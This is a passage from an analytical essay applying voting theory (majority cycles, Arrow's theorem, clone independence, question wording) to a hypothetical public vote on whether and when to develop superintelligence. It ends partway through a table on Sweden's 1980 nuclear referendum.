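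For superintelligence, national rivalry and the concentration of power could have a similar effect. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 59% considered competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% considered the risk of uncontrollable systems a good reason not to, and 65% said the same of the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have accepted both rivalry and loss of control as good reasons, and they could weigh the two differently for each option. Someone worried about rivals might accept a treaty that binds every country but reject a short national pause, even though the treaty is more restrictive.

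With two issues, each policy is a point on a map. Its east–west position shows how tightly it restricts development, and its north–south position shows how widely it spreads control of the technology. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Suppose the ideal points of three voters form a triangle. Any policy lies off at least one side of the triangle. Moving the policy straight towards that side brings it closer to the ideal points at both ends, so two of the three voters will support the move. This is true of every point on the map, so whichever policy is chosen, a majority will prefer another.

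Charles Plott showed in 1967 how unusual the exceptions are. In the standard case, the proposed policy is one voter's ideal point, and the other voters must form pairs who want to move it in exactly opposite directions. If one of them changes position slightly, the balance usually fails. On a map, the balance has to hold in every direction at once, whereas a line has only two directions and the median voter always has at most half of the others on each side.

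This argument assumes that voters can propose any policy on the map. A ballot with four fixed options is less likely to produce a circle, because the policy that would beat the leading option may not be on it. This may be one reason why Barbaro and Kurella found so few circles, even in elections with several underlying dimensions. Legislators come closer to meeting the assumption. They can amend a bill or combine options, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, which makes it easier to find a proposal that defeats the current one.

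### Whether discussion brings people onto one line

Some theorists hope that discussion can lead voters to place the options on the same line. In a 2003 article, John Dryzek and Christian List argued that people who have to give reasons for their preferences tend to identify the issues that matter to the choice. They may then agree on what they are disagreeing about, which List calls "meta-agreement". Ottonelli and Porello break this process into three steps in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (2012). People first agree on the issue at stake, then on where each option stands on that issue. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by their distance from it.

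Maya and Jonas could agree in the first step that the choice is about restriction, but they would not complete the second, because they expect the conditions to be met at very different times. They could complete it only if discussion brought their forecasts closer together. The 33 invented voters who want either a permanent ban or open development would not complete the third step, because they rank the middle of the line last.

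List and colleagues tested whether discussion has this effect in practice, using nine Deliberative Polls that covered 13 issues in all. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing material. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts who disagree with each other. At the end, they answer the original questions again.

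For each issue, List and colleagues found the line on which the most participants had single-peaked rankings, and calculated the share who did. They expected discussion to matter less for issues that had already received a lot of public attention.

| Public attention before the event | Issues | Average share before | Average share after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% | +14.1 |
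| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% | +11.6 |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% | −0.6 |

Across all 13 issues, the average share rose by about 10 points, from 51% to 61%. The rows are only roughly comparable because the issues had different numbers of options. With three options and no ties, some line always fits at least two-thirds of the voters, so the 75% for the high-attention issues is less impressive than it looks. With four options, the minimum is one-third.

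The largest increase came on a question that resembles the choice over superintelligence. In New Haven, Connecticut, 132 people ranked four policies on sharing property-tax revenue among nearby towns: full local control, voluntary agreements, state incentives and a state requirement to share. The share of participants whose rankings fitted the best line rose from 52% to 80%, and the Condorcet winner changed from state incentives to voluntary agreements. These options had an obvious order from least to most compulsory, which Delay and Conditional lack.

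Agreement on a first choice fell in nine of the 13 cases, so the participants did not simply converge on the same answer. An experiment within the New Haven event also suggests that the discussion itself caused the increase. Half of the participants discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half discussed the local airport first. In each half, most or all of the increase on revenue sharing came in the period that included discussion of that topic.

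Learning seems to matter too. List and colleagues divided participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The share fitting one line rose by an average of 15 points among the more knowledgeable half and 5 points among the rest. On the high-attention issues, it rose by 8 points among the more knowledgeable and fell by 11 among the rest. This counts against the suggestion that participants were merely copying politicians' positions, although factual knowledge is only a rough measure of how carefully someone has thought.

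Superintelligence is hard to assign to a row of the table. It has reached Congress and attracted well-known campaigners, but most people in Bryson Gillette's survey claimed only a basic or working knowledge of AI. List and colleagues would expect a weekend of discussion to help most if people had not yet thought much about the subject. If public argument has already had the same effect, such a weekend might add little.

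Even a large increase in the share of voters who fit the same line wouldn't guarantee a Condorcet winner. List and colleagues ran simulations with three options and found that a Condorcet winner becomes more likely as that share rises. But suppose that in another invented electorate of 100, 49 voters rank Build, Conditional, Never, another 49 rank Conditional, Never, Build, and two rank Never, Build, Conditional. The line Build, Conditional, Never fits 98 of them. Build still beats Conditional by 51–49, Conditional beats Never by 98–2, and Never beats Build by 51–49, so no option beats both of the others. The two voters who don't fit the line can create this cycle because the two main groups are evenly matched.

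### Objections to agreeing on the issue

Ottonelli and Porello object that the three steps demand much more agreement than the theory's supporters admit, though they don't dispute that people who completed all three would have single-peaked rankings. If everyone decides that safety is the only value that matters and agrees on how safe each option is, they will all rank the options the same way and have nothing left to vote on. To keep some disagreement, they need two opposing values, such as safety and the benefits of superintelligence. They must also agree that an option offering more of one offers less of the other.

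People would find it difficult to agree that these options lie on one line from permissive to restrictive. Bostrom thinks rushing could be dangerous but a badly timed pause could increase the danger, so a stricter option isn't always safer. Someone mainly concerned about the concentration of power would have to set that concern aside or accept that it orders the options along the same line as safety. Ottonelli and Porello conclude that this kind of agreement leaves little room for people with different values and may be even harder to reach than agreement on which option to choose.

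Ottonelli and Porello also discuss two examples from the economist Jonathan Aldred. In the first, people agree that the issue is hair colour, but colours have no natural order from least to most. In the second, they agree that the issue is hair length, but some might like very short and very long hair and dislike anything in between. Ottonelli and Porello reply that such a person is really judging something else, perhaps how fashionable the hair looks. The 33 invented voters could similarly say that they care less about how strict a rule is than about whether everyone will obey it. That would make their ranking reasonable, but they still wouldn't be ranking the options along the same line as everyone else.

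The New Haven result suggests that discussion can bring rankings closer to one line without full agreement on values. Ottonelli and Porello's argument is more of a problem for the explanation of this result than for the measurements. List and colleagues allow for another explanation, in which people adopt the rankings of political leaders they trust. If the leaders' rankings fit one line, their followers' rankings will too, even if few followers have thought about it.

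Discussion could also make matters worse. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated people who revise their rankings as they deliberate. The rankings generally moved towards a looser version of single-peakedness, in which a voter can like several neighbouring options equally. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create inconsistent group preferences rather than remove them, whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement.

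Those results come from a model. The participants in the Deliberative Polls were ordinary citizens with trained moderators and no position to defend. Diplomats negotiating over superintelligence would have instructions from their governments, which could make them more like Rafiee Rad and Roy's biased participants.

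## What Arrow's theorem rules out and what it leaves open

If discussion doesn't lead voters to arrange the options along one line, a group could try to avoid a majority cycle by changing the counting rule. Condorcet and other early theorists had studied particular rules one at a time. Kenneth Arrow instead listed conditions that any reasonable rule should meet and asked which rules meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that no rule does when there are more than two options.

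Stated exactly, the theorem applies to any finite group of two or more voters choosing among three or more options. No rule for turning their rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted rankings: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- A complete and transitive group ranking: the group compares every pair of options, perhaps as a tie, and if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
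- The Pareto condition: if every voter prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

### The conditions applied to the four options

With 24 possible rankings of the four options, three voters can produce 13,824 different profiles. The first condition requires a rule to work for all of them, including those where some voters want a permanent ban or open development. Arrow's reason was that people often choose a rule before they know what the voters want. This fits a vote on superintelligence well, because negotiators would probably settle the procedure years in advance, and a single research result in the meantime could change how people rank Delay and Conditional.

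Majority voting fails the second condition because it can produce a circle, as it did with the 100 invented voters, and a circle is not a ranking. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow expected a group to be consistent in the way a person is. Arrow later gave a different reason for the condition, that a transitive ranking keeps the final choice from depending on the path taken to reach it. A full ranking would also show which option to turn to if the first choice fell through, for example if Conditional came first but states could not agree on the conditions.

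All 100 invented voters prefer Conditional to Delay, so the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too. But voters can agree for incompatible reasons. Those who want to build might prefer Conditional because they expect a quick proof of safety, while those who want a ban might prefer it because they expect no proof at all. At least one of these expectations is wrong, so the voters' unanimity is weaker support for the group's preference.

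The Borda count violates independence. It gives each voter's first choice among four options 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0. With the original rankings of Ines, Omar and Ruth, Conditional gets 6 points and Delay gets 5. Suppose Ines changes her ranking from Build, Delay, Conditional, Never to Delay, Build, Never, Conditional. She still prefers Delay to Conditional, and Omar and Ruth haven't changed their rankings. Yet Delay now has 6 points and Conditional has 5, so the group's ranking of the two has reversed.

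This condition concerns changes in voters' rankings while the list of options stays fixed. People often confuse it with the demand that removing an option from the list should leave the order of the others unchanged. Some scholars think Arrow confused the two himself, because he illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the votes are in.

A dictator in Arrow's sense is a voter whose preference between any two options becomes the group's, whatever the other voters prefer. In the original three-voter example, the majority ranking is Conditional, Delay, Never, Build, which is also Omar's ranking. He is on the winning side in all six pairwise contests, but he isn't a dictator, because Ines and Ruth would outvote him if they both disagreed with him.

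### Why the other conditions produce a dictator

Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, starts with any rule that meets the first four conditions and shows that one voter must be a dictator. With the four options, his first proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose every voter ranks Never either first or last. Then the group must also rank it first or last. Otherwise the group would rank some option, say Build, at least as high as Never, and Never at least as high as another, say Delay. Let every voter move Delay above Build while leaving Never in place. Nobody has changed their view of Never against Build or Never against Delay, so by independence the group still ranks Build at least as high as Never and Never at least as high as Delay. By transitivity, it ranks Build at least as high as Delay. But every voter now prefers Delay to Build, so this breaks the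 Pareto condition.
2. Start with a profile in which every voter ranks Never last, so the group does too. Let the voters move Never from last to first, one voter at a time. Once they have all done so, the group must rank it first. Step 1 rules out any position in between, so one voter's move takes Never from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top. Call this voter Vera.
3. Now let Vera rank Build above Never and Never above Conditional. The voters who moved before her keep Never first, those after her keep it last, and all of them rank Build and Conditional however they like. Everyone's view of Build against Never is the same as just before Vera's move, when the group had Never last, so the group prefers Build to Never. Everyone's view of Never against Conditional is the same as just after her move, when the group had Never first, so the group prefers Never to Conditional. By transitivity,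 the group prefers Build to Conditional, as Vera does. By independence, it would do so wherever the voters had put Never. The same argument works for any pair that doesn't include Never.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with Delay as the option that moves. This identifies a voter who decides every pair without Delay, including Build and Never. That voter must be Vera, because her move in step 2 changed the group's ranking of Build and Never while everyone else stood still. Moving Build instead covers the one remaining pair, Delay and Never. Vera therefore decides every pair.

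The proof relies mainly on independence and transitivity. Independence lets us move Never up or down in voters' rankings without changing how the group ranks Build and Conditional, and transitivity lets us infer a third comparison from two others. Both steps need a third option. In *Dictatorial profiles*, Bonifacio (2026) gives a different proof that also needs a third option, and notes that the conditions need not produce a dictator when there are infinitely many voters. That exception doesn't apply to a vote by the world's finite population.

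### What the theorem does not show

Arrow's theorem is about voting rules, and a rule can fail Arrow's conditions without causing trouble in a particular vote. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) describes Massimo D'Antoni's result that, if voters have no ties in their rankings, any rule that meets the Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship conditions must produce a circle for *some* profile. The rule may still work well for most other profiles, as majority voting did for Ines, Omar and Ruth. The rarity of circles in real elections is therefore not evidence against the theorem.

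Arrow's theorem also leaves room for some rules to be better than others. It only separates rules that meet every condition from rules that don't, so a rule that breaks independence in a few close votes is grouped with one that ignores the ballots and always returns Never. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and people can reasonably judge some failures worse than others.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to votes between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only two-option rule that always gives a winner or a tie, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to added support. Responding to added support means that if an option is winning or tied and a voter shifts towards it, it must win.

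### The ways out

The theorem no longer applies if voters' rankings are limited in certain ways, for example if they are all single-peaked on one line from permissive to restrictive and the number of voters is odd. The organisers could hope for such rankings, but they could hardly reject a ballot for not being single-peaked.

A ballot with only two options would avoid the problem more simply, but somebody has to choose the pair, and that choice would determine the result. With the 100 invented voters, Build, Conditional and Never would each win or lose depending on which of the others it faced. The vote would be decisive and, by May's standards, fair, but to defend it, its organisers would need a good reason for leaving out the other two options.

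A third possibility is to ask only for a winner. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* distinguishes rules that rank all the options from rules that pick one, and a world vote might need only the second kind. One such rule, which Ines manipulated, adopts the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise keeps the status quo. With the 100 invented voters, development would continue, although 64 of them would prefer a permanent ban. The rule always produces a result, but the losers might not accept it. It also provides no second choice if the first proves unworkable.

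Weakening transitivity is less promising. A weaker condition could let a group treat A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, while still preferring A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this leads to an oligarchy if Arrow's other conditions remain in place. Its members get their way whenever they all agree, and each can block any group preference that goes against their own. A council of the United States and China in which each had a veto would work like this.

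Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. One remedy is to have voters grade each option and then order the options by their median grade, which is the middle one when the grades are listed from best to worst. Each option's median depends only on its own grades, so this method meets a version of independence adapted to grades. Suppose the three voters, with their original rankings, give these invented grades:

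| | Build | Delay | Conditional | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Good | Acceptable | Poor | Terrible |
| Omar | Terrible | Acceptable | Good | Poor |
| Ruth | Terrible | Terrible | Poor | Good |
| Median | Terrible | Acceptable | Poor | Poor |

Delay has the best median grade, even though Omar and Ruth both prefer Conditional to it. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that grading lay outside his theorem and "changes the nature of voting". But the method works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Ines may call Never terrible because it would leave her without a cure for a disease, while Ruth calls Build terrible because she expects it to kill everyone.

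Adding up numerical strengths of preference makes this problem harder. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough to escape an impossibility result, because the rule must also compare those strengths between people. In a vote on superintelligence, someone who counts the loss of all future generations could report a number large enough to outweigh everyone else. Capping the numbers would prevent that, but could give human extinction and a delayed medicine the same score.

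The last way to avoid Arrow's result is to drop independence. The Borda count meets Arrow's other conditions, and *Aggregation* shows that it also meets a weaker form of independence, under which the number of options a voter places between A and B may matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Gerry Mackie sees little wrong with this and objects to calling an option "irrelevant" when it is on the ballot. In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' views of Ralph Nader could reveal something about how they compared Al Gore with George W. Bush. Similarly, a voter who places Never between Build and Conditional may see a larger gap between those two than a voter who ranks them next to each other.

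Dowding (2006) tests this idea in *Can Populism Be Defended?* with an example adapted from Mackie. A reception will serve only one of six drinks. Five business school guests rank beer first and coffee second, while four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. Beer wins a majority vote by 5 to 4, but coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to 25, which seems to take the theologians' objection into account. Dowding then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school guests rank them just below beer, and the theologians rank them at the bottom. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 to 56, although the theologians still can't drink it. The difference in points between two drinks on a guest's ballot depends on how many others are ranked between them, and therefore on who wrote the list.

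Dowding concludes that no ranking method captures such "urgent" preferences, and that a liberal society protects them with special rights instead. People who think superintelligence would kill them could claim a right not to face that risk, whatever the vote. But a dying patient might claim a right to the treatment that superintelligence could bring, and someone would still have to decide between the two claims.

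### Whether humanity could be said to have decided

Suppose the world held a vote, Conditional won, and its supporters announced that humanity had decided. The political scientist William Riker gave reasons to doubt such claims in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He was criticizing populism, which he defined, according to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, as the view that the people's will should be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law.

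Dowding separates two arguments in Riker's book. The first, which draws on Arrow, is that different reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, and the only way to check which is correct is to apply yet another rule. The outcome therefore depends on the procedure as well as on the voters, and there is no single will of the people for it to reflect. The second is that voters may misreport their preferences and organisers may manipulate the agenda, so nobody can be sure that a result reflects what people really wanted.

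The example of the 100 invented voters supports Riker's argument. After one two-option vote, campaigners could announce that humanity had chosen Build by 69 to 31, and after another, that it had chosen Never by 64 to 36. Both counts would be accurate, but neither would show what humanity wanted from the full list.

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the most detailed reply to Riker, Mackie argues that cycles and manipulation are too rare, and do too little damage, to undermine democracy. He re-examined Riker's historical cases, including the claim that such manipulation led to the American Civil War, and rejected nearly all of them. He also found a tension in Riker's case, because showing that an organiser manipulated a vote requires some idea of what the voters really wanted. Dowding considers the historical work the best part of the book but criticises Mackie for setting aside a clear case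 in which two researchers used the agenda to steer a flying club's choice of aircraft.

*Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015) recounts that in 1986 Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn thought a populist could answer Riker in several ways. One answer is that a popular will could exist even if votes reveal it imperfectly, just as a thermometer can be slightly wrong about a real temperature. On this view, a world vote for Conditional would be evidence of what humanity wants, and stronger evidence if other fair procedures gave the same result. This answer works less well for the 100 invented voters, because their rankings are fully known and the procedures still disagree.

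Mackie's case is strongest when one option beats all the others. If the world's voters resembled the original Ines, Omar and Ruth, a majority would prefer Conditional to each alternative, and we could reasonably say that they had chosen it. Even so, Dowding partly defends Riker. A complete account of what people want would rank every possible state of society, while a ballot covers only the options that somebody put on it. A vote for Conditional over three alternatives would show little about whether people preferred it to a mixed package like the Sanders–Casar bill.

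More limited claims can survive Riker's argument. For the 100 invented voters, any rule that meets the Pareto condition will rank Conditional above Delay. "Humanity has rejected Build" describes the same voters less well, because Build loses to Never but beats Conditional. The Future of Life Institute's poll on a conditional prohibition was one-sided enough to suggest that likely American voters really do prefer Conditional to Build. It shows much less about whether they prefer Conditional to Never, and nothing about the rest of humanity.

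Riker still supported democracy, but on the more modest ground that voters can remove officials who perform badly. Mackie replied that if election results are arbitrary, officials have little reason to behave well. Dowding answered that "arbitrary" doesn't mean random, and that elections can discipline officials as long as bad performance makes removal more likely. This defence would apply to a government that mishandled a five-year delay, since voters could replace it and change course. Elections offer much less protection against a decision to build that went fatally wrong before the next vote, and no world electorate could vote out the members of a treaty council.

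## How the list and wording of options change the result

Adding four drinks to Dowding's list changed which drink won the Borda count. Taking an option off the list can also change the winner. The 100 invented voters rank the four options like this:

- 36 voters: Build, Conditional, Delay, Never
- 31 voters: Conditional, Delay, Never, Build
- 33 voters: Never, Build, Conditional, Delay

Conditional wins the Borda count when the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. All 100 voters rank Delay below Conditional, so an organiser might drop Delay to keep the ballot short. With three options left, the places earn 2, 1 and 0 points, and Build wins.

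| Option | Points with Delay on the ballot | Points without Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 174 | 105 |
| Conditional | 198 | 98 |
| Never | 130 | 97 |
| Delay | 98 | – |

### Why Delay decides the Borda count

On each ballot, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it, so its total is the sum of the votes it would get in pairwise contests against each of the others. Conditional's 198 points are 31 against Build, 100 against Delay and 67 against Never. Build's 174 points are 69 against Conditional, 69 against Delay and 36 against Never. Because nobody preferred Delay to Conditional, removing Delay takes 100 points from Conditional, more than half its total, but only 69 from Build. Conditional's lead of 24 then becomes a deficit of 7.

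Whether or not Delay is listed, 69 voters rank Build one place above Conditional, which gives Build a 69-point advantage. The other 31 voters rank Conditional first and Build last. With Delay on the ballot, those two options are three places apart, so these 31 voters give Conditional a 93-point advantage, and it finishes ahead of Build. Removing Delay puts the two options two places apart and cuts that advantage to 62 points, so Build finishes ahead.

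The 31 dislike Build just as much when Delay isn't on the ballot, so it's hard to defend the Borda count by saying that the extra point records how much they dislike Build.

Anyone who can add options could exploit this to change the result, even with options nobody wants. Suppose supporters of Build propose a fifth option, "Build, but keep all safety research secret", and every voter ranks it immediately below Build. The five ranks are now worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and Build beats Conditional by 274 to 229. Supporters of Conditional could regain the lead by adding two equally bad versions of their own option.

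### Splitting an option into versions

The economist Nicolaus Tideman defined this problem precisely in 1987. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. They need not be identical, and voters may all prefer one to another. Conditional and Delay are clones for the 100 invented voters. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other option wins. The Borda count fails this test because Conditional wins when Delay is on the ballot and loses when it isn't.

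Plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins, fails in the opposite way, because clones take votes from each other (vote splitting). Among the 100 voters, Build wins a plurality vote with 36, ahead of Never with 33 and Conditional with 31. Suppose the ballot instead offers two versions of Build, one run by private companies and one by a public laboratory, and Build's supporters split 20 to 16 between them. Never then wins with 33 votes, although 67 voters prefer Conditional to Never.

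Splitting Conditional into several versions would not change the winner here, but it could change how people interpret the result. If 12 voters wanted scientists to judge the conditions, 10 wanted a treaty council and 9 wanted a referendum, no version would get more than 12 votes, and Conditional would look like a fringe view even though it was only five votes behind the winner as a single option.

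Splitting Delay would make no difference here because none of the 100 voters ranks it first. In a different invented electorate, 40 voters favour Delay, 35 Build and 25 Never, so Delay wins. If the drafters replace Delay with halts of ten, twenty and fifty years, its supporters might split 16, 14 and 10, and Build would win with 35. Yet 65 voters would prefer each of the three halts to Build, assuming that Delay's supporters prefer a halt of any length to Build and that Never's supporters rank Build last.

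Halts of different lengths may not be clones, though. A voter who hopes to benefit from superintelligence in their own lifetime might see a ten-year halt as tolerable and a fifty-year halt as little better than Never. They could easily rank Conditional between the two. Listing the lengths separately would then give voters a real choice that an unspecified "delay" would hide.

Splitting an option could also change a poll's headline. In Bryson Gillette's question on superhuman AI, the conditional answer led "never" by 34% to 30%. If the pollsters had offered two versions of the conditional answer and its supporters had split 20% to 14%, "never" would have been the most popular answer. Grouping answers instead combines their support, so a campaigner could report the same results as 64% for never or conditional, or as 66% for anything except never.

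Some rules avoid the problem when the options really are clones. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its ballots to that voter's next remaining choice. With the original 100 voters, Delay is eliminated first and Conditional second. Conditional's 31 ballots then transfer to Never, which beats Build by 64 to 36. If the ballot had three versions of Conditional, their votes would combine behind one version as the others were eliminated, and the final count would be the same.

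Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, is also independent of clones. It accepts pairwise majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. The Schulze method, which compares chains of majorities, is independent of clones too. Rules based on grades resist clones as long as voters give each option the same grade whatever else is listed. People may not do this, since a mediocre option can look better next to a terrible one.

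### Polls with different lists of answers

Pollsters also choose which options to offer, and recent polls on AI are hard to compare because their lists are so different. Bryson Gillette had respondents rate several approaches to "advanced AI" one at a time. A Fox News poll set two approaches against each other (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Public First also offered two positions in a poll for Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany (To Pontiki, *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο*, 2026). A YouGov poll distinguished slowing AI from stopping it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). A poll by the research centre AP-NORC measured opinion on the speed of development (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

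| Poll | Subject | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Advanced AI | Support or oppose each approach separately | 73% for slow, heavily regulated development; 64% for an immediate pause until proven safe |
| Balara, December 2025 | AI | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful; 2 in 10 rapid |
| To Pontiki, September 2026 | AI | Pause because AI is already advanced enough, or continue for significant benefits | 45–51% pause; 30–40% continue, depending on the country |
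| CBS News, September 2026 | AI | Positions that included slowing down and stopping completely | Very few for stopping completely; more for slowing down |
| Labow, September 2026 | The pace of AI in the United States | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast; about a quarter about right; 8% too slow |

Three different views each had 64% support in these surveys. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI, and 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait for proof of safety. A year later, 64% of AP-NORC's respondents thought AI was developing too fast. Someone with that last view could still rank Build first if they wanted companies to slow down without any legal barrier.

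"Pause" has no fixed meaning. The pause in Bryson Gillette's survey would last until researchers had proved the technology safe, so it is a form of Conditional that starts immediately. The pause in the Public First poll would stop further development to reduce the risks, but it had no stated end, so people who supported it might have wanted Delay, Conditional or Never.

Rating approaches one at a time lets people support several that could not all be law at once. Because 73% and 64% add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have supported both an immediate pause and slow, regulated development. Some may have wanted one after the other. The answers of people who worked in AI or machine learning are harder to explain. Heavily regulated development was their most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. Separate ratings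 help find proposals that many people could accept, but they don't show which one people would choose.

A two-way choice forces people to decide, but people with very different views can choose the same answer. The "careful approach" in the Fox News poll would suit people who want a permanent ban as well as people who want to build superintelligence with good safety tests, so we can infer little about support for any legal restriction from the 8 in 10 who chose it. The Public First poll offered a sharper choice, and support for a pause was close to half in all six countries. Each answer also included a reason, so people who favoured a pause but did not think AI was "already advanced enough" would have had to accept a reason they disagreed with to choose it.

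What the question is about may matter even more. Few people in the CBS News poll wanted to stop AI completely, while 30% in Bryson Gillette's survey said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. These findings are compatible because someone who wants to ban superintelligence may be happy to keep ordinary AI, such as medical tools and chatbots. In a Live Science reader poll on whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence, 46% chose to stop development now. That answer also referred to AI development in general, so the difference from the CBS result may come from the self-selected sample as well as the question.

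The list may also leave out an option people want. According to CBS News, Americans preferred to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The country can do both only if China slows down too, and an option worded only as "slow down" could mean a slowdown by both countries or by the United States alone.

Questions about the same thing can give different results. In September 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure the same month was 64% of adults. Part of the gap may come from comparing voters with adults, and the rest could come from either the sampling or the answers offered.

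People can also reject a statement without accepting its opposite. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, but only 35.6% agreed that, given the benefits, it would be irresponsible *not* to create it. Someone who thinks people may create AI but have no duty to would disagree with both statements. A campaigner could use either figure to claim support for Build, but the 49.5% figure shows only that many people reject an absolute moral objection.

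### Changes of wording and changes of question

Strictly, a framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same option lead people to choose differently. Most of the differences between these polls aren't framing effects, because the pollsters described different technologies or offered different policies. If support falls when "pause" becomes "permanent ban", respondents may simply be reacting to the difference between the two policies.

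After a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, YouGov found that 58–61% of Americans supported a pause and 19–23% opposed one, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran a similar poll that April with what it considered a more neutral description, and estimated 51% support and 25% opposition. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, while one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000 signatories.

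The more neutral wording may have reduced support by 7 to 10 points, but the comparison doesn't prove it. One of YouGov's versions also included a short opposing statement, and support was still 60%. Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents from a different online pool and adjusted the results to represent the whole population.

Two polls can differ substantially for reasons besides wording. Rethink Priorities also estimated that 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In January 2023, Monmouth University had found 55% support with a very similar question. This 15-point gap is larger than the gap on the pause question, where the wording differed more.

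The list of answers may also have a large effect. In Monmouth's poll, 9% expected AI to do more good than harm and 46% expected equal amounts. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations and found that 48% expected more good than harm and only 19% expected an even balance. The extra options may have let people who leaned slightly one way say so. But Monmouth also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which could have made respondents more pessimistic.

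Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by randomly splitting a sample and giving each part a different version of the question. An early experiment of this kind, reported by Donald Rugg in 1941, is directly relevant to Conditional. In one group of Americans, 62% said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but in a comparable group only 46% said it should forbid them. Not allowing something and forbidding it have the same practical result, but "forbid" sounds harsher. The gap may not be the same size for superintelligence, but the experiment is a reason to test both verbs before a vote.

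### "Forbidden unless" and "allowed if"

Drafters could word the conditional option as "development is forbidden unless the conditions are met" or "development is allowed if the conditions are met." Read literally, each gives only half of the rule, though many readers would take them to mean the same thing. The first leaves open whether development is allowed once the conditions are met, which is also a gap in the Statement on Superintelligence. The second leaves open whether it is allowed before then.

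The choice between "forbidden unless" and "allowed if" matters when nobody has established whether the conditions are met, perhaps because the tests were inconclusive or the judges could not agree. With "forbidden unless", development stays illegal. With "allowed if", a court might infer a ban. If it didn't, a company could go ahead in the meantime, because existing law currently permits development. The wordings also suggest different burdens of proof. Under "forbidden unless", the company has to show that its system is safe, whereas under "allowed if", a government that wants to stop the company may have to show that the system is unsafe.

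The same two defaults exist in other industries. Drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine, while software companies can usually release a program without it. About three-quarters of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported regulating advanced AI like pharmaceuticals, and regulating it like software was also among the three most popular approaches. More than a third must have supported both, although the defaults conflict. Respondents may have approved of the idea of regulation in each case without thinking about what would happen if no one made a decision.

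The default could change how some of the 100 invented voters rank the options. If development could continue while a case was undecided, some of the 31 who put Conditional first would probably prefer Delay. They would be responding reasonably to a different policy, not showing a framing effect. A ballot could remove the ambiguity by saying that development is forbidden until a named body finds that the conditions are met, that development is then allowed, and that the ban continues if there is no finding. If people still answered differently when pollsters changed only the verb, the wording would be the cause.

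### Sweden's three ways to phase out nuclear power

Sweden's referendum on nuclear power, held on March 23, 1980, combined several of these problems on one ballot. Nuclear power had divided Swedish politics since 1973, and the government collapsed over internal disagreements in October 1978, according to *Opposition to nuclear power* by Vattenfall, the state-owned power company. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

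The Social Democrats then switched to supporting a referendum, and the parties agreed to hold one by the middle of 1980. In a text published by Sveriges riksdag, the Swedish parliament, the conservative Moderate Party complained that the Social Democrats' sudden turn had prevented a final decision on the government's energy bill. The Moderates still took part in the talks about the referendum.

Parliament set out three options, called "lines", in a special law issued on January 17, 1980. Party leaders committed themselves to one line or another. The official results are in Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980):

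| Line | Main party support | Proposal | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderates | Phase out nuclear power as fast as jobs and prosperity allow, using at most 12 reactors in the meantime | 904,968 | 18.9% |
| 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, plus energy conservation and public ownership of major power plants | 1,869,344 | 39.1% |
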